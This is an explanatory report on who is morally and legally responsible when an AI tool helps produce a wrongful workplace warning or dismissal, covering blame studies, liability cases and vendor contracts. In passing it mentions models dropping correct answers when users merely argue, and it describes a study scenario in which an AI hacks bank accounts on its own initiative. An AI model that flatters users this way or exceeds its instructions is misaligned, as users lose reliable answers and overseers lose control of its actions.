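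Kiener's view is harder to accept when applied to one of the developer's engineers, who worked on a general language model used by thousands of companies. It is odd to think that this engineer owes Ben an explanation for his warning. Kiener accepts that a small contribution may bring a weaker duty to answer, but he insists that the duty exists. Ben would probably benefit more if the vendor explained the fault to his employer and the employer passed the explanation on to him.

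Someone might object that even if all these people answer, there could still be nobody to blame. Kiener replies that defenders of the gap must explain why anyone needs blame once a fair practice of answering is in place. But answers can't always replace blame. If Carla tells Ben that she never opened the thread because she was in a hurry, he has his explanation and also a good reason to resent her. Kiener does accept blame when the answers reveal a fault, so it makes sense for an employer to find out what everyone did before looking for someone to blame.

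### Many hands

Organisations had trouble assigning blame long before AI. Political theorists call one version of this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible for what.

The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew had left doors open, the person who should have checked them hadn't, and the designers had produced an inherently unstable ship. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concludes that several people were responsible and that the difficulty is knowing how responsible each one was. *Responsibility Gaps* recounts a different lesson that Pettit draws from the disaster. The official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts identified no individual who was seriously enough at fault. If each person's fault was modest, their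 combined faults may not account for a disaster on that scale.

Ben's case looks more like the ferry than like Matthias's lift. The vendor may not have tested long message threads, the employer may have bought the tool without a trial, the adviser skimmed, and Carla didn't check. On this reading, AI involves more people and makes their roles harder to trace, but it creates no new kind of moral problem. Better records would then help a good deal, because they could show who had seen which version of the timeline.

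Records help less when a procedure produces a decision that none of its participants supports. Pettit describes a committee that will cut pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. The committee can approve the cut this way even if every member opposes it. Ben could likewise receive a warning that no panel member supports if the panel voted on three questions and company policy required a warning whenever a majority said yes to each.

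| Panel member | Did Ben change the code late? | Did he fail to tell Ana? | Did the change cause the failure? | Would this member warn Ben? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Personnel adviser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The policy issues a warning |

Each member can truthfully tell Ben that they didn't think he deserved a warning. Software makes such arrangements easy to build. A company could have the tool answer one question, the adviser another and Carla the third, and let a program combine the answers. Every answer might be reasonable, yet nobody would have judged that Ben deserved a warning.

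Pettit proposes holding the organisation itself responsible, as an agent separate from its members. This is attractive in the case of Ben's employer because the company adopted the rule that combined the votes, bought the tool and set the time limits, and it can change all three, whereas Carla can only be more careful next time. But saying "the company failed" can become a way to avoid naming anyone. Some manager presumably approved the rule, and those who blame the company should still find out who it was.

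### Could the AI system itself be to blame?

If it were appropriate to blame the AI system itself, there would be no gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that it isn't appropriate today, because blame makes sense only for something that other people's reactions can affect, mentally or physically. The ability to suffer wouldn't be enough on its own, since a dog can feel pain but people don't hold it morally responsible when its tail knocks over a vase.

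The chapter leaves open whether machines could be blamed in the future. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one with microchips that send the same signals, and raises the question of whether it would still be nonsense to think that a machine could feel pain. Even if it were not, people might be slow to start blaming machines.

If Carla tells the tool that it left out Ben's message, it will probably apologise. The apology is poor evidence of remorse, because some models also give up an earlier answer when a user merely argues with them. The vendor can retrain the tool, but this only repairs it, as a mechanic repairs faulty brakes.

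If blame must be able to hurt its target, Pettit also has a problem, because a company has no feelings of its own. He could reply that a company feels blame through its members, who lose pay, pride or their jobs and can respond by changing what the company does, but nothing comparable happens inside Carla's tool.

### The moral crumple zone

The worry so far has been that too few people deserve blame, but somebody may also get blame they don't deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this danger and examines well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash and absorbing the force. In an automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control. But this moral crumple zone protects the system, "at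 the expense of the nearest human operator", as The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* quotes her.

The Observer's examples are the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. Rules can create the problem, as with airline pilots. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, while US regulations keep the pilots legally responsible throughout.

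Carla could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the company gives her ten minutes per case and, to keep the messages private, shows her only the tool's timeline. When Ben complains, the vendor says its tool only makes recommendations, and the company says Carla signed. Both are right, and Carla is left with all the blame for a mistake she had almost no chance of catching.

But people who work with automated systems are sometimes at fault. If Carla had the thread on her screen and a free afternoon to read it, Ben is right to blame her, and calling her a crumple zone would be an excuse. Her blame depends on whether she could realistically have reached a different result. Her signature doesn't show that she could, and neither does a policy that makes her "accountable".

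A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can also occur together. Carla may be blamed for the missing message because hers is the only name on the letter, even if nobody deserves blame. Matthias now stresses power more than machine learning. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

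### Whom people blame

Experiments give some support to the fear that blame falls on the nearest human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four online studies with 296 to 602 participants each. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, in which the second member was either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal audit had found the team responsible for a mistake, but the story didn't reveal which member had made it. Participants then rated responsibility from 0 to 100, with higher numbers assigning more of it to themselves or to a named employee.

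| The team's mistake | Person rated | With a human colleague | With an AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7 |
| Falsified client finances (study 2) | An employee | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 | 13 or 14 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11 |
| Loans too large to repay (study 3) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10 |
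| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | An employee | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10 |

The paper gives two different averages for the falsified finances, but the pattern is the same with either one. In every comparison, participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. They did so even when judging themselves, although people usually try to shift blame.

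Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI system as less free to choose. In the second study, perceived freedom statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the effect. In the fourth study, the degree to which participants thought their teammate had a mind did not explain the effect. The evidence for perceived freedom is only suggestive, because the researchers did not vary it and measured it after participants had assigned responsibility.

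The studies have other limits. The researchers didn't publish an analysis plan before collecting the data (preregistration), and all four studies used invented stories about bank loans. In most of them, participants rated responsibility on a slider between the human and the teammate, so anyone who thought that software can't be responsible for anything had to move the slider towards the human. The higher figure may therefore reflect a low opinion of the AI's capacity for responsibility rather than a harsher view of the human.

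Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) preregistered their main tests in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* They first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity. Some had read advice from a human or from GPT-4 that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 Americans judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point took three from the decision-maker. The researchers later converted the points into cash and carried out a randomly selected share of the punishments.

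People who chose selfishly without advice received 5.4 points of punishment on average. After selfish advice, this fell to 4.35 points if a human had written the advice and 4.33 if the AI had. Those who ignored generous advice received more punishment, 6.2 points after human advice and 6.0 after AI advice. The content of the advice therefore affected punishment, but its source made no detectable difference. For selfish advice, the data are compatible with a difference between human and AI sources of at most about a third of a point in either direction.

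Leib and colleagues also asked how responsibility should be split between decision-maker and adviser. When people followed selfish advice, the adviser's share averaged 37.8% for a human and 35.7% for an AI, so the decision-maker's share was about two percentage points higher with the AI. The result was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

### How the two results fit together

The experiments found effects in the same direction on stated responsibility, but the effect was several times larger in the bank studies. One likely reason is that participants in those studies didn't know who had made the mistake and had to guess. Many probably assumed that the human could have overruled the AI. In the money experiment, everyone knew who had chosen to keep the points, so they had much less to guess.

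The questions also differed, since dividing responsibility between two parties is a different task from deciding what one of them deserves. A juror might think that Carla bears 60% of the responsibility when her adviser is a person and 90% when it is a tool, and still want the same penalty because she was equally careless both times. Leib and colleagues suggest a version of this explanation, but also that a two-point difference may have been too small to change what people did, or that evaluators weren't willing to pay for extra punishment.

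In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided the problem of dividing blame into shares by having participants rate each party separately. In their stories, an AI system hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, average blame was 87 out of 100 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, the figures were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. In both cases the ratings add up to more than 100, so these participants, like Kiener, didn't treat blame as a fixed total to be divided. When a story also mentioned the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they didn't see the AI as less of a cause.

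This limits how far the bank studies apply. If Carla tells the tool to draft a warning for Ben, observers will probably blame her. If she asks it to "deal with the release problem" and it sends Ben a warning on its own, they may blame the tool more, even though she chose to give it that freedom.

The punishment results also suggest that Carla has an uncomfortable incentive to agree with the tool when she is unsure. People were more lenient towards someone who had followed bad advice than towards someone who had rejected good advice, and they may judge managers the same way. This remains a guess, because choosing money over charity isn't the same as misjudging a colleague.

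### Why blame is not proof of fault

The experiments show whom people blame. Whether they also show who deserves blame depends partly on an old dispute that, according to Oimann and Tollon, underlies much of the debate about responsibility gaps. Many philosophers think it is right to hold a person responsible only if that person already is responsible, usually by having enough control and knowledge. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people's practices of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment, determine what being responsible is.

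On the first view, a survey of blame is only evidence about psychology. Surveys matter more on the second view, but even there a majority can be wrong. If most people started to blame young children as they blame adults, the children still would not be blameworthy. Strawson's followers usually deal with this by requiring that a reaction also be fitting, and counting how many people have a reaction doesn't show whether it is fitting.

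Participants in the bank studies assigned blame without evidence of fault, because they had no information about what either team member had done. It is reasonable to suspect that an employee had the power to overrule the software, so Nyilasy and colleagues go too far when they say that an even split would have been the correct answer. But this is only a suspicion about typical cases, and Carla's employer can find out whether she had access to the thread, how much time she had, and whether anyone had told her that the timelines leave things out.

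It should find out even if Carla says the mistake was hers. In three of the four bank studies, participants took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, although nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong. Carla may feel guilty for the same reason, so her apology to Ben doesn't show that she was at fault.

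## Who is legally liable for a wrong decision?

Legal liability corresponds only loosely to moral blame, and the company may owe Ben nothing even if the decision against him was plainly wrong. Suppose nobody found his missing message in time, and the company dismissed him based on the tool's timeline. He could consider suing Carla, the company, the vendor that sold the tool or the developer of the model inside it.

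### Why the employer is usually the defendant

Ben's contract was with the company, which ended it. Carla only acted on the company's behalf, and employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work. The AI tool can't be liable because it isn't a legal person, so Ben can't sue it and it has no money to pay him.

The tool can still affect whether the dismissal was lawful. British tribunals expect a reasonable investigation, so Ben has a strong claim if Carla never opened the message thread. But if she read everything she could find, and Ana had deleted the message, the dismissal could be fair even though Ben was innocent. In the United States, most employers can dismiss someone for a mistaken reason or for no reason, so Ben might have no claim even if Carla had been careless. Many wrong decisions leave nobody liable, as was true long before employers had AI.

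| Claim | Britain | EU countries | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair dismissal | Normally after two years' service, due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027 | Depends on national law; in Germany, after six months in firms with more than ten employees | No general right, except in Montana |
| Discrimination | From the first day | National laws that follow EU directives | Federal law covers employers with at least 15 staff, or 20 for age claims |
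| Breach of contract | Mainly pay for the notice period | Depends on national law | Only if a contract or binding policy limits the power to dismiss |
| Breach of a collective agreement | Usually only if its terms are part of Ben's own contract | Often legally binding | Enforceable, usually through arbitration |

A person claiming discrimination must show more than a mistake. Suppose English is Ben's second language and the tool tends to classify stiff, formal English as evasive. If it therefore recommends dismissal more often for people from other countries, Ben may have a claim even though nobody intended that result. American lawyers call this disparate impact, and British lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

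Contract claims can be more useful before a dismissal than after it. In *Edwards v Chesterfield Royal Hospital* (2011), Britain's Supreme Court held that employees generally can't recover damages for a job loss caused by their employer's breach of its own disciplinary procedure. But while the disciplinary case is still under way, a court can order the employer to follow the procedure. Chhabra, the psychiatrist whose employer had altered the investigator's report, won an order that stopped a disciplinary hearing.

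If Ben received only a warning, his ability to challenge it would depend largely on the country. A French employment tribunal can annul a warning that is unjustified or out of proportion. In Britain he would need to show discrimination or a breach of contract. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Muldrow* (2024), an American who alleges discrimination has had to show only "some harm" to the terms of employment, but a warning that doesn't affect pay or prospects may not meet even that test.

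In Britain and the EU, people can also claim compensation under data protection law for harm caused by a breach, such as an automated decision that Article 22 forbids. The harm can be distress as well as lost pay. The employer is again the main defendant. A vendor that handles the data on the employer's behalf is liable only if it broke its own duties or went against the employer's instructions.

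Carla herself has less to fear from a lawsuit, although this too depends on the country and the claim. In Britain, an unfair dismissal claim can be brought only against the employer, but a manager who discriminates can be personally liable alongside the employer under the Equality Act 2010. American courts don't hold individual managers liable under the main federal discrimination statutes. The federal appeals court for the western states reasoned that Congress can't have meant to expose individual employees to liability when it had exempted small employers.

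In theory, a British employer can also make a careless employee repay what her mistake cost. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), where a lorry driver reversed into his father. Employers rarely try it, and Carla's employer would look foolish suing her for relying on a tool it had told her to use.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot indicated that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. Air Canada's policy, given on another page of the same website, didn't allow that, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

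Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among law academics, reproduces the passage. The argument would have been odd even without a chatbot, because companies are routinely liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

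Rivers held that Air Canada owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on.

The *Moffatt v. Air Canada* ruling is better known than its legal weight warrants. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. A commentary on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed automated tools. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but another court seems unlikely to accept Air Canada's argument.

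Moffatt's case would help Ben most if a chatbot had misled him directly. If the company's personnel chatbot had told him he had 14 days to appeal when the procedure allowed seven, and he had missed the deadline, his position would be close to Moffatt's. The case fits his dismissal less well because it was Carla, not Ben, who relied on the tool's timeline.

### Can the vendor be liable as an employer?

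In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software vendor Workday in a California federal court, instead of suing the employers that had rejected him. He claimed that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's personnel software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection came at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

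Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and that the statutes apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected most of that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (12 July 2024). The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeal courts in other parts of the country had already held that an outside firm becomes an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing. Deciding which applicants to reject is one of those functions, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed it to Workday's tools, so Workday could be liable as an employer in its own right.

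Lin thought it made no difference that software did the work. She relied on an older case in which an outside administrator calculated pensions from tables that gave men higher payments. She reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

She also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor built a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college and hid this from the employers using it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. So nobody would be liable for that discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as an agent, which is the best argument for the theory.

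Lin also limited the theory. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and exclude everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker wouldn't be the employer's agent, because the program plays no part in the hiring decision. The same is true of a company whose email service delivers the rejections.

Mobley lost several other arguments. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, since it didn't find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had alleged no facts showing that it meant to discriminate. His federal case therefore continued only as a disparate impact claim. Under the federal statutes on race and disability, he can win back pay and court orders on such a claim, but not damages for distress.

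### Mobley v. Workday since 2024

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants could choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test at that stage as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. According to HR Dive, she was persuaded by the federal employment commission's long-standing view that it does.

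On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed because California law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The claims could also cover applicants in other states, since Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. In the latest ruling, reported on 6 July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

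The applicants asked on 14 September for permission to bring a wider class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to split the age group into individual cases. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anybody. In 2024 Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and Workday now disputes the facts on which the agency theory depends. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, that customers switch on and configure the features, and that there is "no evidence" the tools ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection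 or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That similarity is weaker evidence than a comparison of rates would be, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway.

### From hiring to discipline

Mobley's case is about hiring, but little in Lin's reasoning depends on that. She said employers could otherwise pass decisions such as firing, promotion and pay to outside tools without anyone being liable for discrimination. Employers also traditionally handle discipline themselves, so a vendor whose tool issues warnings automatically would be an obvious candidate for liability as an agent.

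A tool that only recommends warnings is a harder case. Lin treated recommending candidates as a form of participation in the decision, but Mobley also alleged that Workday's software rejected people without human involvement. The vendor can argue that the company never handed over its function if Carla studies the evidence and often disagrees with her tool, but that argument is much weaker if she signs whatever the tool proposes. A timeline tool falls between a recommendation and Lin's spreadsheet, because it selects what Carla sees but doesn't propose what to do about Ben.

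A disparate impact claim requires evidence that the tool affects one group significantly more than another. A company that issues 30 warnings a year provides little such evidence, but the vendor's customers together may issue thousands. A worker might therefore find it easier to prove a discrimination claim against the vendor than against his own employer, provided that the customers all use the tool in much the same way.

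The agency theory also covers only discrimination. If the tool drops messages at random, it isn't discriminating, so Ben gains nothing from arguing that the vendor counts as an employer. He could try suing the vendor for negligence, but British and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no contract with the careless party. The company may be able to recover some of its own losses from the vendor if their contract allows it.

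The developer is even further from liability. Carla's company never delegated any disciplinary function to the developer, whose model may serve thousands of businesses for unrelated purposes, so the developer looks more like the email provider in Lin's example. Its position would be different if it sold employers its own tool for making personnel decisions.

### American state rules

No federal statute deals specifically with AI in employment decisions. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases lower priority, but workers can still sue, as Mobley did. Several states and New York City have added rules. The table lists the main ones, including Colorado's, which starts to apply in less than a month.

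| Rule | Applies from | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | 5 July 2023 (enforcement) | Yearly independent bias audits and advance notice for hiring and promotion tools |
| California, civil rights regulations | 1 October 2025 | Apply state discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep records for four years |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Forbids AI use with a discriminatory effect, including in discipline and dismissal, and requires notice to staff |
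| Connecticut, SB 5 | 1 October 2026 | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Decisions from 1 January 2027 | Notice before use, disclosure after an adverse decision, and human review |

Of the rules now in force, Illinois's matters most for a disciplinary tool because it explicitly covers discipline. New York City's rule wouldn't help Ben, and it has had little effect even in hiring. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective".

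Connecticut's rule probably changes less than its publicity suggests, since it is doubtful that blaming the AI was ever a good defence. The rule does save claimants from having to argue the point. Mills adds that Connecticut's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but doesn't have to, so testing doesn't guarantee protection. The state's fuller notice requirements start in October 2027.

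Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The Act would have required a duty of care, a risk management programme and impact assessments. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops all three and relies on notices and a few individual rights, according to the law firm Ogletree. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists record-keeping and human review among the remaining duties. If a tool materially influenced a decision against an employee, the employer must describe the tool's role within 30 days, according to CFO Dive. Ben could learn from such a description that the timeline existed, which he would need to know before he could challenge it.

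### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In Ben's case, the vendor is the provider and Carla's company is the deployer. The developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including giving technical information to companies that build on it.

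The heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In employment, these include systems meant for recruitment, for decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of the working relationship, and for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that recommends warnings very probably falls into this category. Systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case are also high-risk, as are systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. An ordinary disciplinary meeting is unlikely to count as dispute resolution in that sense, but the employment category covers it.

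The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, test its accuracy, design it to keep logs and allow human oversight, and supply instructions that explain its limits. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. If a vendor's instructions warned that timelines could omit messages, and the company gave Carla no access to the messages, the company would be in breach rather than the vendor.

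A deployer can also become a provider by accident. If Carla's company sets up a general chatbot to recommend dismissals, it changes the system's intended purpose and may take on all the provider's duties. Few employers that experiment with a chatbot are likely to have the testing records those duties would require.

These high-risk duties do not apply before 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Breaches can then bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the money goes to the state, and the Act gives Ben no right to compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Ben could complain to a regulator and use any breach as evidence in another claim, such as one for unfair dismissal.

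### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does let people claim directly from a manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but one that is substantially changed by a software update or by an AI system's continuous learning counts as a new product from the date of the change. A tool that Carla's company bought last year could therefore come under the new rules later.

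Some of the directive's principles seem to help Ben. According to its introductory text (Council of the EU, 2024), a warning can't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including a user's lack of concentration. A vendor therefore couldn't rely on a notice telling managers to check every timeline. If the fault lay in the underlying model, Ben could also claim against its developer, as the maker of a defective component.

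The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A wrongful dismissal mostly causes lost pay, and a wrongful warning mostly damages someone's reputation, so most victims of a bad disciplinary decision would get nothing under the directive.

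A narrow exception covers psychological harm, which counts as personal injury if it is medically recognised and certified. If the dismissal caused Ben a depressive illness, he might claim for that illness and the income he lost because of it. He would still have to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused his illness. Defectiveness depends on whether a product is as safe as the public may expect, and a court might decide that a bad timeline makes the tool useless rather than dangerous. The company couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim under it.

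### Why arbitrators rarely pay

Unlike Ben's employer, arbitrators in the United States are generally immune from lawsuits over how they decide a case, much as judges are. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 protects them unless they act in bad faith. The organisations that administer arbitrations usually share this immunity. Immunity lets arbitrators rule against rich or aggressive parties without fear of being sued, and stops losing parties from reopening every case by suing the person who decided it.

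Arbitrators' immunity is harder to justify when the arbitrator let a machine decide. In *Baar v. Tigerman* (1983), a California appeal court refused immunity to an arbitrator who never produced an award, because immunity protects the act of judging and he had failed to judge. A party could argue by analogy that an arbitrator who signed an AI system's award also failed to judge. This argument would be harder to make in England, where the statute protects even the "purported discharge" of an arbitrator's functions. However, an arbitrator who signed an unread award and presented it as their own might be acting in bad faith, which the statute does not protect. It is also unclear whether an organisation's immunity for administering arbitrations would protect it if it made a defective AI arbitrator.

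The losing party's usual remedy is annulment. In the Quebec case, annulment freed Osman from Jeanniot's award but did not give it the C$1.2 million it claimed or compensate it for the more than eight months between the award and the judgment. Both sides now have to pay for a second arbitration, including the health authority, which had no part in Jeanniot's use of AI. A court can order the side that loses an annulment case to pay some of the legal costs of that case, and an English court that removes an arbitrator can order the arbitrator to repay their fees, but neither payment covers the losses from a bad award.

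The same would be true if Ben's union took his dismissal to an arbitrator who left the decision to an AI tool. A court might annul the award, and a second arbitrator might order Ben's employer to give him his job back and pay the wages he had lost.

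## Who owns the AI system's output, and on what terms is it supplied?

If a tribunal orders Carla's company to compensate Ben for an unfair dismissal, the company may try to recover some of the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer. Their contracts largely determine whether they succeed. The contracts also determine who owns the timelines and letters the tool produces. People can easily mistake owning a letter for being responsible for the decision in it.

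A company legally owns a decision letter if it holds the rights to the text. It controls the record if it holds the prompts, drafts and logs that show how the letter was written. The judgment in the letter is Carla's only if she made it herself and is ready to defend it.

Holding legal title to a letter is different from owning the judgment in it. When Carla writes to Ben without AI, British and American law normally give her employer the copyright, because writing such letters is part of her job. The judgment is still hers, because she weighed the evidence. If she signs a letter that the tool wrote and she barely read, her employer may again have title, but nobody at the company has made the judgment. A contract can transfer title to a letter Carla has never read, but it doesn't enable her to explain the letter to Ben.

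### Title to the text

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers keep their rights in what they submit and own the outputs, as far as the law allows. Anthropic also transfers to them its own rights in the outputs, "if any". OpenAI uses nearly the same words in the May 2025 version of its business agreement. The "if any" is sensible because copyright may not protect a text without a human author, which may leave little to transfer. An older copy of Google's cloud terms, reproduced with a Japanese translation in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, similarly treats generated output as the customer's data and disclaims ownership.

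OpenAI adds that output may not be unique. Two employers could therefore each own a warning letter almost identical to the other's, one to Ben and one to an engineer in another country.

The customer in these contracts is whoever buys from the developer. Carla's company bought its tool from a vendor, so the vendor is the customer, and the company gets only the rights that the vendor passes on. The company would need to read its contract with the vendor to find out whether it owns Ben's letter.

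### Who pays if the recommendation is wrong?

Anthropic and OpenAI make their customers responsible for checking outputs. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must evaluate whether outputs suit its purpose, including whether a human should review them. The customer also accepts that factual statements in outputs may be "false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date, and must warn its own users not to rely on them without checking. A vendor that builds on Anthropic's model must therefore pass this warning on to Carla's company. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer is "solely responsible" for how it uses outputs and for evaluating their accuracy.

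Google gives a more pointed warning in its disclaimer for Workspace, its office software. In the older wording that appears in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*, Google says output may be inaccurate and isn't intended to meet the customer's "regulatory, legal, or other obligations". A British employer's duty to investigate before dismissing someone is one of those obligations, so an employer that relied on an unchecked timeline to fulfil it would be acting against Google's warning.

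Anthropic and OpenAI supply their services "as is". OpenAI does promise that the service will work broadly as its documentation describes, but not that its output will be accurate. A timeline that omits Ben's message would probably not breach either contract.

The developers do promise to cover their customers' costs from legal claims that the service or its output infringes somebody's intellectual property. This promise is called an indemnity. Google Cloud says its version covers both the data Google used for training and the output, provided the customer follows responsible practices. Such an indemnity might help if the tool copied a paragraph from a consultant's manual into Ben's letter and the consultant sued, but it wouldn't help if the letter falsely accused Ben.

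Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the indemnity for output doesn't apply if the customer has modified the text. Carla could therefore weaken her company's protection against copyright claims by rewriting a bad draft. She should rewrite it anyway, because few people sue over the copyright in a warning letter.

The customer gives an indemnity in return. OpenAI's customers must cover claims by outsiders that relate to their content, to the applications they build or to use that breaches the agreement. Anthropic's customers must cover claims that relate to their inputs or to use that breaches its usage policy, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's misconduct or breach. If Ben sued the developer over his dismissal, the vendor could therefore have to cover the claim.

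Both companies exclude liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and generally limit their remaining liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's limit does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, also describes a 12-month limit in OpenAI's business terms.

Suppose an employer buys an AI system directly from its developer for £12,000 a year, and a tribunal orders the employer to pay an employee £45,000. If the contract limits the developer's liability to 12 months' fees, the employer would bear at least £33,000, even if it proved that the developer had broken the contract and caused the whole loss. In practice, the employer would probably bear the full £45,000.

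Courts may refuse to enforce some of these exclusions, and a large customer may negotiate better terms. The contracts also cannot reduce Ben's rights against his employer, because he never agreed to them. Their division of risk is easier to defend for the developer of a general model, which knows nothing about Ben's company, than it would be for a vendor that advertises its tool for disciplinary cases. Carla's employer should therefore press the vendor to promise that its timelines are complete, since the vendor can test them.

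### Usage policies on employment and legal decisions

Developers also restrict what customers may do with their models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on decisions about people. According to ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026. It classifies some recommendations as high-risk, including those about "disciplining, suspending, or terminating a worker" and about the outcome of a civil, administrative or arbitral matter.

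| Developer | Human involvement | Duty to tell the person affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A qualified person must meaningfully review a high-risk recommendation, with authority to change it | Yes, the person must learn that AI produced the recommendation, but not which model |
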